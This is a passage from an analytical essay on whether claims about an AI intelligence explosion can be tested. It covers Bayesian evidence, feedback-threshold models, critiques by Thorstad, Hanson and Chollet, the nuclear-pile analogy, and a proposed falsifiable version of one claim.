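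Fermi could have specified everything a testable threshold claim needs. He was predicting when k would reach 1 in one particular pile, foil readings tracked its approach, and a crossing would show within minutes. If the activity had still levelled off well past layer 56, the forecast would have been wrong.

People who make threshold claims about AI often don't specify which system they mean. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. In a software explosion, AI improves only software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also improves chip technology, and in a full-stack explosion, it improves chip production as well. An AI-technology explosion could happen even if the software loop were too weak to drive an explosion alone. Someone who predicts only "an intelligence explosion" can therefore switch to a wider loop whenever a narrower one fails to produce an explosion.

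A testable claim also needs to state how long after the crossing faster progress should appear. In Burtsev's model, a system just past the threshold can amplify improvements so slowly that its progress looks ordinary for years. Without a stated delay, any amount of ordinary progress is consistent with a recent crossing.

### What the absence of an explosion shows

Under Bayes's rule, the odds on a hypothesis after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A claim too vague to make an observation more likely therefore gains no support from it.

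Suppose someone gives 50 per cent credence to the idea that some level of capability will set off an explosion. They don't know which level, so they spread this credence evenly over ten levels, 5 per cent on each. AI then passes the first five levels without an explosion. This was certain if there is no threshold but had a one in two chance if there is one, so the odds of a threshold fall from 1:1 to 1:2, a probability of one third. The probability falls to one sixth after eight levels and to zero after all ten.

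Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent probability that a threshold exists, but says only that it would lie somewhere above AI's current level, whatever that is. There would then have been no explosion so far whether or not a threshold exists. Each level AI passes without an explosion multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. To be testable, the claim would have to say where the threshold might be, even if only as a range of levels.

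A threshold's location can also be so uncertain that testing the claim is pointless. If the first person had spread their credence over a thousand levels, five levels without an explosion would have lowered that credence only from 50 to 49.9 per cent.

The next step can become riskier even as the probability of a threshold falls. In the example with ten levels, the chance that the next level sets off the explosion is 5 per cent at the start, 6.7 per cent after five levels and 9.1 per cent after nine. It rises because the remaining credence, though smaller, is spread over fewer levels.

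Passing levels without seeing an explosion is weaker evidence against one if explosions become visible only after a delay. If the delay is two levels, passing five without seeing an explosion rules out a start at only three of them, and the probability falls to 41 per cent instead of 33.

Measuring the feedback directly can provide evidence for or against a threshold without waiting for an explosion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measured feedback at the fifth level has a 90 per cent chance of being at least 0.8 if there is a threshold ahead, and a 30 per cent chance if there isn't. If the probability of a threshold was one third before the measurement, a result of at least 0.8 would raise it to 60 per cent, and a lower result would cut it to about 7 per cent.

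### Thorstad: which quantity, and why would it keep growing?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case that the growth claims lack support. He first identifies the quantity that is supposed to grow as the general intelligence of self-improving machines, as in Good's argument. He grants, for the sake of argument, that this is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence.

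He objects to the growth rate. Most defenders of the hypothesis expect machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so growth has to stay fast over that whole range. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years.

Many defenders therefore assume faster growth. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. (Moravec's realistic version uses the same equation, with people contributing at a constant rate and machines in proportion to their ability.) Bostrom gets this growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. He supports the assumption with a scenario in which capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, which he considers roughly in line with past progress.

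Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold.

This is a flaw in Bostrom's argument, but correcting it does not change the result much. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21.5 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about 4.2 times. By Jones's equation, r is about 5. If AI did all the research on chips, its labour grew in proportion to their capacity, and researchers never duplicated one another's work (λ = 1), the growth exponent p would be about 1.8, compared with 2 in Bostrom's model once the machines do most of the work. Although chip research became much less productive, it would still have been far above the threshold.

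Declining research productivity therefore does not by itself rule out an explosion. The research workforce could grow fast enough to make up for the decline, though fields differ widely in how much growth that would take. Thorstad also cites drug research, where a billion dollars led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

His other reasons include bottlenecks and the physical limits on chips, which could end growth whatever the current value of r. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance.

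One reply to Thorstad is that whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess progress that is linear on one scale is exponential when measured in odds of winning. Thorstad anticipates this and invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate, though it could become infinite while AI still lacked important abilities.

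Another reply is to measure algorithmic efficiency instead of intelligence, as recent feedback models do. This answers the question of which quantity is meant, but it may not support the conclusion Thorstad's opponents want, that machines will far surpass people. A thousandfold gain in efficiency may only mean a thousand times as many workers of the same ability.

Thorstad also argues that the singularity hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence because it starts with a low probability. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false raises a starting probability of 50 per cent to 91 per cent, but raises one of 1 per cent to only 9 per cent. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the conclusion if they start with different probabilities. A low starting probability seems right for the claim that intelligence will grow hyperbolically over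 many orders of magnitude. It is harder to justify for the claim that r will stay above 1 for the next ten doublings of efficiency, because estimates of r in other fields fall on both sides of 1.

### What local measurements can settle

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Even if the thesis held then, it might not hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

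*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* turns this objection into a general result. Whether growth is singular depends on how A's growth rate varies with A all the way to infinity. Measurements cover only a finite range of A, and the relationship beyond that range can reverse the outcome. Local measurements therefore cannot confirm or exclude singular growth without an assumption about the form of the relationship.

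In two hypothetical cases, anyone who measured p before it changed would have predicted the wrong outcome. Both start with A = 1 and an initial growth rate that would double A every year. In the first, p is 0.9 until A reaches 1,000, which takes about 14 years, and the percentage growth rate falls throughout. Then p rises to 2, and A goes to infinity less than three years later. In the second, p is 1.1 until A reaches 1,000, which takes about seven years, and the percentage growth rate rises throughout. Then p drops to 1, and A grows about fourfold a year without ever reaching infinity.

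If p is constant, one accurate measurement of it is enough to decide the question, but that measurement doesn't test whether p is constant. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30, which readers of the economic models might take as a sign of hyperbolic growth. If the pattern continued, A would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never reach infinity.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which world population became infinite in 2026. A simple hyperbola that goes to infinity in that year and passes through the 1975 population of 4 billion gives 1.6 billion for 1900, which is correct. But it gives 7.8 billion for 2000, when the population was about 6.1 billion, and 34 billion for 2020, when it was about 7.8 billion. The claim was testable because it specified a quantity, a curve and a date, and it failed. The curve's good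 fit over most of a century had not shown that it would hold for another fifty years.

Proponents therefore can't infer a coming singularity from a few years of accelerating progress or from a measured feedback above 1, and sceptics can't rule one out by pointing to feedback below 1 today or to research having become harder in the past. Ord still counts such measurements as some evidence, and suggests also looking at how the feedback has been changing and how far generation times can shrink. A firm lower limit on generation times would exclude singular growth whatever the feedback, but establishing one also requires knowledge of future technology.

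Threshold claims are easier to test when they cover a finite range. For example, observing the next ten doublings of efficiency can show whether the feedback stays above 1 over that range. It can't show what happens afterwards, but for most practical purposes that thousandfold improvement matters more than whether the curve eventually reaches infinity.

### Hanson: untested ideas and ordinary feedback loops

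Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about "foom", their slang for a sudden takeoff in which an AI rapidly improves itself. Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* sets out both positions. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's main concept, optimisation power, was untested. He thought people should test new theories on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. For example, a theory of how Einstein had his insights should also work for ordinary insights. For the effects of AI, he preferred theories that economists had already tested on past growth.

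Yudkowsky answered that those theories assume nobody ever makes human brains bigger, faster or better designed, so they would fail in the situation under discussion. Hanson replied that he did not object to studying better brains and only wanted people to use tested tools. Economists have since done much of what he asked by putting AI labour into Jones's equation. The result does not clearly support either side, because the estimates of r are too close to 1.

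Hanson also argued that feedback loops are common and usually undramatic. A larger population produces more inventions, cheaper transport allows larger markets, and better equipment opens up more land for farming and mining. None of these loops has let a single group take over the world, and many don't even make growth accelerate.

Hanson illustrated this with UberTool, an imaginary company that claims it will eventually dominate most industries because it has found a set of tools that keep improving one another. Few people would believe it. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build tools that would improve human thinking. Engelbart understood many of the tools that now make teams productive, yet his own team never became radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights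 from a large community as well as a few big ones.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Making a tool 50 per cent better improves a team's performance by only 2.5 per cent if the tool accounts for 5 per cent of that performance, but by 25 per cent if it accounts for half. Engelbart could make typing and editing easier but couldn't change the parts of the brain that think of good arguments.

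This explains why Engelbart failed, but it covers only half of the loop, the tool's effect on the team. To keep the process going at the same rate, a team that is 25 per cent better would have to improve the tool by another 50 per cent, and Yudkowsky's example doesn't show that it could. A tool's share of performance corresponds to AI's share of research labour in the earlier model of partial automation, where the share had to exceed 1/r. Yudkowsky had a good argument that this share would be much larger for AI than for Engelbart's tools, but Hanson could still doubt that r was high enough.

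Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what history shows. Hanson said that humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by similar amounts when they arrived, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to make the arrival of humans by far the most important. Yudkowsky answered that production is a poor measure of improvement in design. If a new kind of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy and hunts 20 per cent better, the land may support fewer wolves, so a better design can lead to a smaller population. Hanson said there was little reason to believe a theory that Yudkowsky couldn't connect to the historical record.

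Yudkowsky argued in his defence that he made only rough predictions, which need less evidence than precise ones. But according to Sotala, his position ruled out an AI that starts out stupid, improves itself to the level of a very smart human and then stops. It also seemed to rule out an AI that its programmers push smoothly from roughly human to mildly superhuman ability without an intelligence explosion. These are useful tests, but they need a way to tell when an AI has reached those levels. Otherwise, a defender of the claim can say that any AI that improves smoothly is not yet advanced enough.

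Hanson doubts a "local" intelligence explosion, in which one AI and a small team start with tiny resources and quickly pull ahead after a big innovation (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Evidence against this version is weaker evidence against an explosion across the whole AI industry, where thousands of groups could supply small insights.

Hanson's later arguments are similar. In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he suggests starting from a very low probability because firms are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly. A forum post, *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, quotes him as saying that a suddenly more powerful system would also have to manage enormous internal coordination problems. The coordination claim is testable because, if he is right, each additional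 AI researcher should bring a smaller gain, and λ would fall.

### Chollet: science already improves itself

The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader version of this objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that science is a self-improving system because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Companies and other institutions also use what they learn to get better at learning. Yet science has progressed at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He concluded that bottlenecks and diminishing returns keep such systems from growing explosively.

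In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) answers a related objection, that superintelligence would take the efforts of a whole civilisation. She points out that people developed the game of Go over many generations, while DeepMind's Go program reached superhuman strength in days by playing against itself. But the rules of Go determine who has won as soon as a game ends, and most research has no comparable test of success.

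A better reply is that science lacks one important part of the loop. Better science gives scientists better tools but has little effect on their brains or their number. We would therefore expect science to progress steadily, as a subcritical loop with people as the outside source. That progress is much weaker evidence about a loop in which better research also produces more and better researchers.

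Human population growth is a historical example of such a loop. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. More people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people. The loop weakened when richer families stopped having more children, which is also why the forecast of an infinite population failed. So Chollet is right that something eventually stops self-improving systems, but they can accelerate for a very long time first. For AI, the important question is how much it improves before something stops it.

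### Whether the nuclear analogy assumes its conclusion

Comparing AI to a nuclear pile assumes that AI research has something like k, and that k can rise above 1. Critics can fairly object that these are the points in dispute. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about two of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. One is that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and the other is that AI might make rapid progress once it can apply general reasoning to its own design. In his view, both reasons restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

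The usual reply to the objection that nothing dramatic has happened in AI is that a nuclear pile also looks inert before it goes critical. Inactivity therefore doesn't rule out a threshold, but it doesn't show that one exists either, because a heap of natural uranium without graphite also looks inert, and no amount of it will ever go critical. Fermi could distinguish the two cases because he had measured k∞ for his materials and could see R²/A approaching zero. The analogy supports a threshold in AI only if someone makes comparable measurements there.

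Another reply is that a risk can justify action before anyone can measure it. A precaution that costs 1 and halves a possible harm of 100 is worth taking if the harm is more than 2 per cent likely. Nobody needs to know k to decide this. Ord lists possible restrictions on self-improvement, including careful monitoring, monthly limits on capability gains, and pauses at set levels.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that now is probably not the right time to work on AI risk. Waiting makes sense if there will be enough warning. But Fermi's team had to have the cadmium strips ready before the pile went critical. If precautions against an AI explosion take longer to prepare than the time between the first clear sign and the danger, people have to start on weaker evidence.

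This reply justifies precautions but doesn't improve a vague claim. If no evidence can lower the probability of an explosion, then none can show that a precaution is no longer needed. Regulators enforcing a monthly limit on capability would also need a way to measure capability, which the vague claim doesn't provide.

### Two loose claims, and a testable version

Hastings-Woodhouse writes that AI is inching closer to a "critical threshold", the point where AI systems become better than top human engineers at improving their own capabilities. This specifies a level and roughly identifies the system, an AI company that automates its own research. The article also gives a reason to expect a surge. Training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company that has trained one automated researcher can run a great many copies.

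This explains why research effort would jump, but not why progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Continued acceleration depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which the article doesn't discuss.

The article's proposed indicator is RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks on which researchers compared AI systems with more than fifty human experts. In a study from November 2024, the systems did better than the experts when both had two hours, and worse when both had eight. Whether AI had crossed the threshold therefore depends on a time limit that the article doesn't set. Burtsev notes that such tests measure parts of the feedback loop but don't show how much an improvement in AI speeds up the next round of development.

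Hastings-Woodhouse also writes that we could "easily cross the threshold without realising". This may be true, since a slightly supercritical system can look ordinary. But with no stated limit on how long the crossing could go unnoticed, a lack of visible change can't count against the claim. The most definite prediction in the article comes from a survey of AI researchers, which defined an intelligence explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of those who responded, 53 per cent gave it at least an even chance.

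A commenter in an online discussion of AI and critical mass made a looser claim, comparing language models to uranium that isn't enriched enough for a bomb. The commenter argued that nothing happens with anything less than weapons-grade material, and that self-improvement likewise dies out at once because the code that models write often doesn't work. The commenter was sure that models would eventually be good enough and progress would then explode.

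The physics is wrong, since the Chicago pile sustained a chain reaction with unenriched uranium, but the mechanism is more promising. If the obstacle is code that doesn't work, the critical quantity might be the share of AI-written code that works, and the process should take off once that share is high. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code merged at Anthropic, and METR estimated that progress there had about doubled in speed, which is a large change but not an explosion. The commenter could answer that the models still aren't enriched enough, and could give that answer whatever happened unless the claim stated how much enrichment is needed.

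Hastings-Woodhouse's claim is easier to repair. With invented numbers, a testable version might read:

> If the leading AI companies are treated as one system, the critical quantity is the total feedback from algorithmic efficiency to its own rate of improvement. The critical value is 1 because growth speeds up above it and slows down below it. The feedback will be at least 1.2 by the time AI systems beat most expert engineers at eight-hour research tasks for the same cost, and randomised trials of successive models will show it rising before then. If efficiency is improving threefold a year when AI systems reach that level, it will be improving at least sevenfold a year two years later, after allowing for growth in staff and computing. If it is still improving threefold a year or less by then, the claim is false.

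The pace after two years would indicate how strong the feedback is. If the pace starts at threefold a year, a constant feedback of 0.8 would slow it to about twofold, and a feedback of 1 would leave it unchanged. A feedback of 1.1 would raise it to about fourfold, so progress would be accelerating, but less than the claim predicts. The link between eight-hour tasks and a feedback of 1.2 is still a guess, but the trials could disprove it before the two years are up.

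The main proposals differ most in how easily someone could measure progress toward the threshold. In the feedback models, the critical value of 1 follows from the mathematics, so observations cannot refute it, but they can test whether AI research will reach it.

| Proposal | Critical quantity | Critical value | Measuring the approach | What would count against an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
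| Turing | Ideas prompted by each idea | 1 | No agreed way to count ideas | Chains of ideas that always die out |
| Von Neumann | Complexity, as a number of parts | Not given | Test whether machines can copy themselves | Self-copying machines whose descendants get no more complex |
| Good | Ability in every intellectual field | Best human performance | Compare machines with people | A machine past this level that can't design a better one |
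| Chalmers | Gain in design ability per gain in intelligence | 1 | Needs an agreed scale of intelligence | Gains that keep shrinking towards a limit |
| Bostrom's crossover | System's share of the effort to improve it | One half | Hard to divide the credit | Growth that slows after the crossover |
| Full automation | Share of research tasks that AI can do | 100% | Count tasks and compare costs | Doublings that take longer once AI does all the research |
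| Cunningham and colleagues | Total feedback on algorithmic progress | 1 | Rough estimates exist | Feedback that stays below 1 as AI improves |
| Burtsev | Feedback relative to rising difficulty | 1 | No direct estimates yet | A ratio that stays below 1 as AI improves |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Skill at improving AI | That of top engineers | RE-Bench, with no time limit chosen | Not stated |
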